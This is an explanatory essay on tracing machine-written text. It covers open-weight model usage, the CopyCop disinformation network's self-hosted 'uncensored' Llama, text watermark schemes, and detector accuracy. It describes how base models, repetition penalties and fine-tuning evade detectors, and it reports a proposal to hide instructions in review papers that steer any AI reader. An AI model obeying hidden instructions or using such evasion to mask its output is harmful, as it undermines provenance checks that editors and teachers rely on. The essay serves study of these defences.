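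These totals are a poor measure of how much prose the models write. OpenRouter counts the tokens that customers send to a model as well as those it writes, so a program that sends a long document and gets one sentence back adds thousands of tokens. Programming makes up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter has classified by use. Open-weight models are also cheap, which encourages heavy use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that they handled about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, but finds that they brought in only about 15% of the money.

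OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users either. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy access directly from Anthropic, so the open-weight share of all AI use is probably much lower. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure partly because its traffic leans towards models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere.

Routing services also miss much open-weight use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day with models its customers have customised. This part of Fireworks's business alone handles more than 280 trillion tokens a week, which exceeds all of OpenRouter's traffic. Lambert calls the existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

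All these counts leave out models that people run on their own machines, the use that matters most for tracing text. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this use, and even a count of users would not measure how much text they generate, because one machine can produce a great deal. A desktop computer with a gaming graphics card can run a small model at about 50 tokens per second. In 24 hours, it can produce over three million words, enough for 4,000 articles of 800 words each.

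### How much of the web is machine-written

Another approach is to look for machine-written text on published web pages. Uko (2026) reports in *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* that Ahrefs, a seller of search-marketing tools, examined about 900,000 newly published pages in 2025 and found some machine-written text on roughly three quarters of them. Ahrefs used its own detector and classed only 2.5% of the pages as entirely machine-written. Most of the others mixed human and machine text, so a page would count if its author had used a chatbot to rewrite one paragraph.

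Counting every page that contains any machine text also magnifies detector errors. Suppose a detector divides each page into 20 passages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written passages. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly report machine text on about a third of pages written entirely by people.

The marketing firm Graphite used a stricter definition in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It ran 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through Surfer's commercial detector. An article counted as machine-written if the detector attributed more than half of it to a machine. The share of articles counted as machine-written passed 50% in November 2024 and then stayed near that level.

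Graphite found that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT existed and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for both errors would lower a measured share of 50% to about 48%. But the 0.6% figure comes from a single hosted model used in a standard way. The detector may miss more text from fine-tuned open-weight models, in which case the true share would be higher.

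Neither company counted readers, so a page that nobody opens counts as much as a popular one. The companies also did not attribute the text to particular models, because their detectors only distinguish machine writing from human writing. The share of the web's machine text that comes from open-weight models is therefore unknown. Routing figures cannot be used to estimate it, since most of those tokens never become web pages.

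### CopyCop

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, probably generates text on its own machines. Recorded Future (2024), a company that investigates online threats, found more than 1,000 invented journalists on 120 of CopyCop's new sites in June 2024. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported more than 300 sites established that year. They posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers, and the network had begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

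Recorded Future attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and says he has support from Russian military intelligence. The operators take articles from real news outlets and have a language model rewrite them, often with a pro-Russian slant. Recorded Future believes they use altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. According to the US Treasury and The Washington Post, Russian military intelligence helped pay for those servers.

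Some of the evidence came from careless publishing. A February 2025 article on a site posing as an American newspaper still contained the model's reply to the operator, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Investigators also found a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models, on a server linked to Dougan. In a television interview, Dougan showed code that called Ollama, which runs models locally. At a Moscow round table, he had also mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, meaning one altered to refuse fewer requests.

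The evidence for self-hosting is strong, but the evidence for which model was used is much weaker. Recorded Future names two likely candidates, both with 8 billion weights, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions that roughly fitted Dougan's description and the date in the article. The date does not match exactly, since Recorded Future says the original model's knowledge ends in March 2023. Many alternatives were available. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with altered safeguards.

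Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3 forbids passing its output off as human work, which CopyCop does by inventing bylines, but Meta has no account it can close or logs it can search. Recorded Future thinks that uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain why so many stray replies from the model ended up on the sites. A more careful operator would check for these before publishing, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

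### Whether open weights caused the loss of control

A single company would have lost control over machine-written text once a competitor offered a good hosted model, even if nobody had ever published a model's weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run competing services, and each can log or mark only its own output. A company that finds no match in its records therefore cannot rule out that a competitor's model wrote the text.

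Open weights removed a method that hosted providers might have used together to identify machine-written text. If all models were hosted, a few companies with complete logs could share a detector, or a government could require each company to answer questions about a disputed text. The answers would have gaps, since a foreign provider might refuse to take part and people can rewrite a model's output, but every machine-written text would have started on some company's servers. CopyCop's operators generated its articles on their own servers, so hosted providers would not find them even if they pooled all their records.

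The policy debate has mostly concerned harm, which is different from loss of control in this sense. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond that of hosted models, search engines and other existing tools. They proposed that anyone assessing a misuse should identify the threat, establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, and only then look for evidence that open models add to it. The assessor should also ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state any assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse, including studies of disinformation and phishing, had skipped some of these steps.

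The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, used a similar comparison in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act.

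Without Llama, CopyCop could have hired writers or opened accounts with hosted providers under false names, though the providers could have closed those accounts. Much of its machine-generated text also seems to be filler. Of 35 sites aimed at American readers, 29 had published only rewritten news when Recorded Future examined them. The false stories that spread widely relied on forged documents, staged videos and friendly influencers. Llama probably made the operation cheaper and harder to interrupt. It's difficult to show that it made the propaganda more persuasive, but much clearer that it affected how easily the text could be traced.

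One objection to the marginal-risk test is that each release raises the baseline by adding to what people can already do. The next model can then pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it released the full GPT-2. Many small increases can add up to a large risk that no single assessment would have detected.

Waiting for evidence is also riskier with open weights than with a hosted model, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if they turn out to be dangerous. This is a good reason to demand more evidence of safety before an open release, but it does not show that a particular model is dangerous. A general ban would take private, self-hosted models away from hospitals and researchers.

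Open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, which gives defenders some time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the hacking ability that hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier. Software companies can use those months to fix the weaknesses that hosted models find. Editors and teachers gain much less from the delay because they have nothing similar to fix before people can use the same writing ability without logs.

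According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By then, a ban on American releases would have missed most of the open-weight models that people were downloading, because Chinese companies had developed them. The United States could still have pressured hosts and download sites within its reach, but this would not have affected copies already in private hands.

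## Watermarks added by providers, 2022 to 2024

While some developers were publishing weights, computer scientists were working out how a company that hosts its own model could mark the text it writes. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where a watermark became his main project. That November, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he explained that most of the harmful uses he could think of, such as plagiarism and mass propaganda, required people to hide that a model had written the text, so a good watermark would make all of them harder.

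Ordinary sampling software uses random numbers that nobody can reproduce afterwards. A provider can replace these with numbers that look random but depend on a key and on the last few words of the text. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them more closely than chance would explain.

### The green list

The simplest watermark of this kind came from the University of Maryland in January 2023. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, colour each token in the vocabulary green or red and favour the green ones. The provider's software goes through these steps for every token:

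1. The model computes a raw score for each possible next token, as usual.
2. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed but random-looking number.
3. That number sets the starting point of a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, g, might be a half.
4. The software adds a constant to the score of every green token.
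5. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

The key is the information needed to repeat the second and third steps. A provider can publish the key so that anyone can check a text, or keep it secret and run the checks itself. Each previous token produces a different split, so no word is always green.

Adding a constant to a token's raw score multiplies its probability by a fixed factor, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A constant of 2 gives a factor of about 7.4. In the sentence "The last ferry leaves at", the model gave "midnight" a probability of 0.40, "six" 0.25 and "noon" 0.15. If "six" is green, the other two are red, and half of the remaining 0.20 is green, the nudge raises the probability of "six" to 0.57 and lowers that of "midnight" to 0.12.

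The nudge has little effect when one word is far more likely than any other. After "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 0.99, and if "Obama" is red, the nudge leaves that probability at 0.93 or more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first described a stricter version that bans red tokens, but that would sometimes prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

To test a text, the detector recolours every token with the key and counts the green ones. It doesn't need the model. If G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text and g the green share, the test score is:

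z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond those expected by chance, and the bottom is the usual chance variation in that number. In a text of 200 tokens with g at 0.5, a person writing without the key would use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector counts 130, then z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which human writing should exceed only about once in 30,000 texts.

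If someone runs the same model on the same prompt but skips the fourth step, the detector can still colour every token, but the colours will not have influenced which tokens were drawn. About 100 of the 200 tokens will be green and z will be about 0, as is typical for human writing. In one example from the paper, an unmarked passage of 56 tokens scored 0.31. A marked passage of 36 tokens, generated with a quarter of the vocabulary coloured green, had 28 green tokens where chance would give 9, and scored above 7.

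The researchers also used a model from Meta's OPT series to generate about 500 news article continuations, each 200 tokens long. The marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, a score of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed had predictable wording, often because the model had reproduced a passage from its training data almost word for word.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. The score grows with the square root of the length, so a text that is 65% green scores 4.2 at 200 tokens but only 2.1 at 50. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name gains a green token each time. Counting each pair of words only once prevents most of these errors.

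### Aaronson's scheme

The green list changes the model's probabilities, so the text sometimes contains a word that the model had originally given a lower probability. Aaronson's scheme does not change the probabilities. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. When several tokens are equally likely, it picks the one with the highest r.

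Aaronson gave the general rule in an interview with Filan (2023). If p is the model's probability for a token and r is the token's random number, the software picks the token with the largest value of r raised to the power 1/p. Suppose r is 0.30 for "midnight", 0.80 for "six" and 0.50 for "noon". The results are about 0.05, 0.41 and 0.01, so the software picks "six". Raising a fraction to a high power shrinks it, and 1/p is high for an unlikely token, so that token needs an r very close to 1 to be picked. Over many sets of random numbers, the software still picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, which is 40% of the time for "midnight" and 25% for "six".

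The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high values of r. These values average 0.5 in text written without the key. In marked text, a chosen token with probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.8 when p is 0.25 but only 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, when the token was certain to come next.

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal, and that in principle a detector could identify which parts of a long document came from the model.

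### SynthID-Text

Google was the first large company to put a text watermark into a widely used product. It announced the method in May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that October, gives the details.

SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software first combines the key with the last four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. The draw and scores for the ferry sentence might be as follows.

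| Token | Times drawn | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| midnight | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| six | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| noon | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dawn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The software pairs the candidates at random. In the first round, "six" beats "midnight", "noon" beats "dawn", and "midnight" is paired with another "midnight", so "midnight" advances. The last pair, "six" and "noon", ties, and the software picks "noon" at random. In the second round, "six" beats one "noon" and "midnight" beats the other. "Six" then beats "midnight" in the final, and the software adds it to the text.

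To test a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and averages them over all rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In marked text, the winner of a first-round match between two different tokens scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both tokens do. If both candidates are the same token, the winner scores 1 half the time, as in unmarked text, so the match adds no evidence.

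Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds. Actually running such a tournament would require more than a billion candidates, but the software can instead calculate how the rounds change each token's chances. With two candidates in each match, each token's chance of winning, averaged over the random scores, equals the probability the model gave it. Larger matches would strengthen the watermark but distort the text. Even with two candidates, watermarking makes the model's answers to the same question vary less.

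Google tested whether users noticed any difference by sending a random share of questions to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. Among rated responses, the share of thumbs-up was 0.01% higher for the watermarked version and the share of thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no clear preference for either.

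Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, since most people never give them, but with this many responses they would probably have revealed any loss of quality that ordinary users cared about. The watermark also slowed generation very little, increasing the time per token on one of Google's smaller models from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds. After the trial, Google began watermarking the text of Gemini and its paid version, Gemini Advanced.

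The trial measured whether the watermark harmed the answers. The researchers tested detection separately, on smaller models, and found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than an Aaronson-style scheme when the wording was fairly predictable, and about as easy when it varied more. They noted that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can make it more so. This leaves less room for any watermark of this kind, so a provider may need longer passages to identify text from a better model.

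### Searching a provider's logs

Rewriting a text weakens all these watermarks, because the evidence is in the exact wording. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that providers search their records by meaning instead. The provider stores every text its model generates, along with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone submits a suspicious passage, the software converts it to a list of numbers in the same way and looks for a close match.

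The researchers tested the log search on a database of 15 million machine-written texts. With the threshold set so that it wrongly matched 1% of human texts, the search found 97.3% of the reworded passages in a set based on books and 80.4% in a set based on Wikipedia. A log search doesn't get worse as models learn to write more like people, unlike a detector that looks for differences between human and machine prose.

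A large chatbot produces far more than 15 million texts, and each stored text makes it more likely that a human passage will match one by accident. The chatbot may also give two people nearly the same summary of an event, and a journalist may write something close to both. Aaronson raised a similar problem with text that a model produces only because hardly any other answer is possible.

Aaronson was more worried about privacy. A provider that tells a stranger whether its model wrote a passage may reveal what one of its customers has been doing. Someone who suspects a colleague of using a chatbot to draft a resignation letter could submit likely versions until one matched. He thought providers might still need to search their logs in serious cases, such as police investigations. A watermark avoids the problem because the provider can test a passage without storing anyone's conversations.

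### Why the marks disappear with downloaded weights

The green list, Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text all work in the sampling software and leave the weights unchanged, which is convenient for a hosted provider. Kirchenbauer and colleagues list among their watermark's advantages that a standard model needs no retraining, and Aaronson liked being able to put a "wrapper" around the model without touching its insides. But published weights don't include the wrapper, so people who run them with an ordinary sampling program produce text without these watermarks. A log search also depends on the host, which must have kept the text.

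The Maryland group watermarked text from OPT, and Google's researchers watermarked text from Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma models, all of which anyone can download. The watermarks worked because the researchers controlled the sampling. If someone else runs the same Gemma weights with ordinary software, the text will score about the same as human writing, even if Google tests it with the right key.

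Google also published the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. Companies that host open-weight models can use it to mark their customers' text. People who run models privately can use it too, but have little reason to. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models because so many separate people run them. Other researchers have tried training a pattern into the weights so that the watermark doesn't depend on the sampling software.

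### The watermark OpenAI did not release

In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing but had not released it. According to the article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, staff had argued about the tool for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

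According to BGR, the newspaper put the tool's accuracy at 99.9%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts were and how many human texts the tool wrongly flagged. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson speaks of more than 99.9% confidence that a particular document came from ChatGPT, which is different from catching 99.9% of such documents.

Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys OpenAI carried out in April 2023. In a worldwide survey, people supported a detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. A company competing for users could hardly ignore the 30% figure, although people don't always do what they tell a survey, and using a product less is not the same as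 leaving it.

OpenAI responded on 4 August by updating its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). OpenAI called the watermark highly accurate but said it was still considering alternatives. It said it had put images and audio first because they seemed more dangerous. It worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, and noted that even a low rate of false positives adds up when people check large volumes of text. One alternative was signed metadata, which produces no false positives, although copying and pasting the text removes it.

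In the later talk, Aaronson said that OpenAI never deployed his method, partly because it worried that customers would hate the idea and move to a competitor. OpenAI did not mention that risk in its update. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced the company's plans for marking text in response to European law.

### A choice between two companies

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that poor incentives have held text watermarks back more than poor technology. The company that adds a watermark suffers if users dislike it, while most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and readers.

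Two hypothetical companies, A and B, have equally good chatbots and 100 customers each. Either company would lose 20 customers if it watermarked its text and the other did not.

| | B marks its text | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks its text** | A has 100 customers, B has 100 | A has 80, B has 120 |
| **A does not** | A has 120, B has 80 | A has 100, B has 100 |

Whatever B does, A has 20 more customers if it does not watermark its text, and the same is true of B. So neither watermarks its text, although neither would lose customers if both did. In 2022 Aaronson hoped that watermarks would become an industry standard, much as the big search engines respect a website's request not to be indexed. He warned that such standards are easier to keep when a few responsible companies are years ahead of everyone else.

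A law could require both companies to mark their text, but customers could still use open-weight models. If 10 customers of each company would rather run a downloaded model than accept a watermark, A and B both fall to 90 customers. Liu and colleagues mention local models as one way users can escape watermarking. They also mention them as an obstacle to regulation, along with competition from countries that have no such rules.

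The example assumes that customers know and care about the watermark. Google marked Gemini's text before its main rivals marked theirs, so the risk of losing customers does not always stop a provider from watermarking. Google also limited that risk by controlling who could use the detector, since students have little to fear from a watermark their teachers can't read. Aaronson complains that people have to apply for access and that Google has been "stingy" in granting it, which leaves his fellow professors without a way to check their students' essays.

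Liu and colleagues point out that if the detector were open to everyone, people could probe it to learn how the watermark works, or forge the watermark to make human writing look like a model's. Restricting access to schools or other trusted groups would mean deciding who qualifies and paying for the system. Liu and colleagues also object to treating a watermark as proof of authorship, since a person may have put a lot of work into the instructions and later edits.

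Their own proposals are for cases where someone would want a watermark. A company can keep its detector private and use it to recognise its own output when collecting training data. An organisation can mark summaries of confidential documents to trace leaks. Conference organisers can hide an instruction in a paper they send out for review, telling any language model that reads it to write in a detectable pattern. If a reviewer uses a chatbot to write the review, the review will carry the mark.

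This last method could work even on a downloaded model, if the model follows the hidden instruction, because the mark comes from the document and not from the sampling software. But it is useful only to someone who controls the model's input. An editor who receives an unsolicited article, for example, has had no chance to plant an instruction.

### Marking casual use

Willison concluded from the OpenAI story that watermarking was ineffective and bad for business, since a determined cheat could choose a model without a watermark. Srinivasan answers that watermarks can still identify most machine-written text if the popular services use them. Many people use the chatbot they know best and paste its answer without trying to hide anything. Srinivasan adds that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

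The value of these watermarks depends on whether people switch to models that don't add them. Suppose students hand in 1,000 chatbot essays, 800 from services that watermark their text and 200 from models that don't. A detector that catches 95% of watermarked essays will find 760, which would greatly help a school that has no other reliable way of checking. If half of the 800 students then switch to a model without watermarks, the detector will find only 380. The students who switch are probably those most determined to cheat, so the school would catch fewer of the cases it most wanted to find. CopyCop's operators already ran models on their own servers, so they would not need to switch.

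## Recognising machine text that carries no mark, 2023 to 2026

CopyCop's articles carry no watermark, and no provider has a log of them, so anyone trying to identify such text has to judge it by its wording. Researchers have built two main kinds of detector to do this. Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Trained classifiers, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, learn the difference between human and machine prose from labelled examples.

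### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models mostly produce words they give a high probability, while people more often choose words a model would rate as unlikely. A statistical detector runs a reference model over the text and computes −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it. Engineers call this value the token's surprise. If the model gives "midnight" a probability of 0.40 and "noon" 0.15 after "The last ferry leaves at", the surprise is 0.92 for "midnight" and 1.90 for "noon". The average surprise over the whole text is its log-perplexity, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote it.

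Unusual prompts defeat this simple test. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage GPT-4 wrote about a capybara working as an astrophysicist. The two subjects rarely appear together, so the reference model predicted the text less well than it predicts most human writing. The detector has no access to the prompt, so it cannot correct for this.

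Stanford researchers tried to improve on the simple test with DetectGPT in January 2023. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks how the changes affect its probability. Almost any change to machine-written text lowers its probability, whereas changes to human writing can raise or lower it. DetectGPT still classed the capybara passage as human, because its score of 0.14 was below the threshold of 0.17.

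Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues developed, compares a text's surprise with the surprise one would expect from a machine continuing the same text:

B = average surprise of the actual tokens / average surprise expected from a similar model's choices

The detector needs two related models to compute the expected surprise. Hans and colleagues used two open-weight Falcon models with 7 billion weights each, one with chat training and one without. Suppose both models give "midnight" a probability of 0.40, "six" 0.25, "noon" 0.15 and "dawn" 0.20. The expected surprise is 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.20 × 1.61, or about 1.32. If the text continues with "midnight", the ratio of actual to expected surprise at this position is 0.92 / 1.32, or 0.69. If it continues with "noon", the ratio is 1.44. To score a whole text, the detector averages the actual surprise and the expected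 surprise separately over all positions, then divides the first average by the second.

Human writing scores about 1, and anything below 0.901 counts as machine-written. An odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the capybara passage scored 0.73 and Binoculars classified it correctly. In tests on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. It does badly on texts that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written.

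### Learning from examples

The best-known trained classifier is Pangram, a commercial product. Its makers explain in the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) that they start with human texts and have language models write a "mirror" of each one on the same subject. This stops the classifier from learning that, say, restaurant reviews are human and essays are not. After a first round of training, they run the classifier over a large pool of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags as machine-written. They add these and their mirrors to the training set and train again, because most texts are easy to classify and the classifier learns more from the hard ones.

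A classifier of this kind needs samples from the models it is supposed to recognise, or from similar ones. Binoculars works without such samples, so it should depend less on any particular model.

### Tests on ordinary chatbot text

Commercial classifiers now make few mistakes on text of reasonable length from well-known chatbots. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector based on RoBERTa. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The free detector wrongly flagged roughly 30% to 78% of human texts, according to a University of Chicago summary of the same title (2025). Chicago Booth reported that all three commercial products became less accurate on passages under 50 words.

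Epoch AI tested the same three products in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all were written before ChatGPT was released. The machine passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For half of the machine passages, the prompt was a few words long. For the other half, it included five passages by one of the 99 writers and an instruction to imitate their style.

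| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Machine passages missed, short prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Machine passages missed, imitated style | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Most of the imitations that the detectors missed were scientific, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction.

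A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, so confirming a lower rate takes a much larger sample. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) put the newest version's rate at 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000. An outside study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), supports a figure of that order. Pangram 4 flagged two of the study's 20,100 older web pages, which should have contained hardly any machine text. But it caught only 71% of the machine texts in the study's non-English test set.

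The products agree less often on real articles, whose authorship nobody has verified. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers gave GPTZero 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had classed as machine-written. GPTZero classed 108 of them as human-written.

### Base models, sampling settings and fine-tuning

Tests on popular chatbots cover only part of what people can do with downloaded weights. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test to go further. It ran 12 detectors on more than six million machine texts, with each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts where the detector allowed this. Some of the machine texts came from open-weight models, both base models, which have only learned to continue text, and models trained for chat. The table shows the percentage of texts that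 three of the detectors caught.

| Detector | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | MPT, base | MPT, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 70.8 |
| GPTZero | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 85.9 |
| Originality.ai | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 76.2 |

Newer detectors have the same weakness. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their chat-trained versions continue the openings of human abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The prompts and lengths matched, and the researchers had filtered out garbled base-model text, so chat training probably accounts for most of the difference.

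Much of what detectors recognise is therefore the polished, regular style that models learn when companies train them to be helpful. Developers of open-weight models often also publish the base version, which produces text without that style. Base models are harder to direct, but someone who wants many plausible posts can write the first few words of each and have the model complete it.

Sampling settings also affect detection. Dugan and colleagues found that a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text, reduced detection by up to 38 percentage points. Binoculars detected every news article from GPT-4 when the model always picked the most likely token, but only 0.1% of those from Mistral with random sampling and a repetition penalty. The hosted models in the test did not offer this penalty, though some had similar settings.

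Fine-tuning can also hide a model's usual style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages from models given examples of an author's style only in the prompt with passages from a model fine-tuned on the author's books. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the first group and 3% of the second. The fine-tuned model was hosted by OpenAI, but people can fine-tune open-weight models in the same way.

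A detector trained on the altered model's own output does much better. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on social media posts, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of human posts. On two sets of posts from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Binoculars caught 2% and 3%, while a classifier trained on that model's output caught 95% and 86%. Investigators rarely have a labelled sample from the model they are looking for, so the classifier's results are closer to an upper limit than to what they could expect.

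### When a new model comes out

Text from a new model can evade a detector trained on older ones, even if the model is unaltered. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts from a scientific journal by reducing each abstract to a list of points and expanding the list into a new abstract. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on these texts and set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

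A classifier trained on a model version's output typically caught 99.9% of that version's abstracts. When the researchers trained only on the same company's earlier versions, the classifier caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way. The other two were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, at 3.8%. These two also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. Detection failed suddenly at particular releases rather than declining steadily with age, so a detector that has worked on several new models may miss most of the next one's output.

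Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering every version at once. The first ran all 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did. It caught at least 98% of each version's texts but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The second used one classifier trained on a mixture of text from all 23 versions. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's, even though its training data included some Muse-Glimmer abstracts.

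Pangram mostly made the second kind of error. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it passed machine abstracts as entirely human at rates from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) had reported no misses among 48,443 machine-written academic texts. Unlike that test, Nakajima and Mizuno's had models rework the content of a short human text, which is closer to how many scientists use them, and it included Muse-Glimmer, which came out after Pangram 3.3.2. Four free detectors, including Binoculars, which does not rely on training samples, missed more than two thirds of the abstracts from every model version.

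Companies can update a classifier to recognise a new model's text once they have samples of it. In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the detector Pangram labelled 66 of 100 abstracts written by the model as human, according to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). Pangram missed far fewer after an update in May. Anyone who used GPT-5.4 before the update had a good chance of going undetected at the time, although a school or journal that kept the texts could check them again later.

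### How many flags are right

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common machine text is, as in the example of the teacher checking essays. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and an editor runs it on 10,000 submissions.

| | 5% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 500 | 100 |
| Machine texts flagged | 400 | 80 |
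| Human texts | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Human texts flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flagged texts that are machine-written | 81% | 45% |

With the same detector, about one accusation in five is false in the first case and more than half in the second. Lowering the false positive rate helps most. At 0.02%, the rate Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the detector would flag only about two of the 9,900 human texts, and 98% of its flags would be right.

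When machine texts come from a model unfamiliar to the detector, it catches fewer of them, and a smaller share of its flags are right. In the first case, if most of the machine texts came from a model like Muse-Glimmer and the detector caught 20% of all machine texts instead of 80%, it would flag 100 machine texts and 95 human ones, so just over half of its flags would be right.

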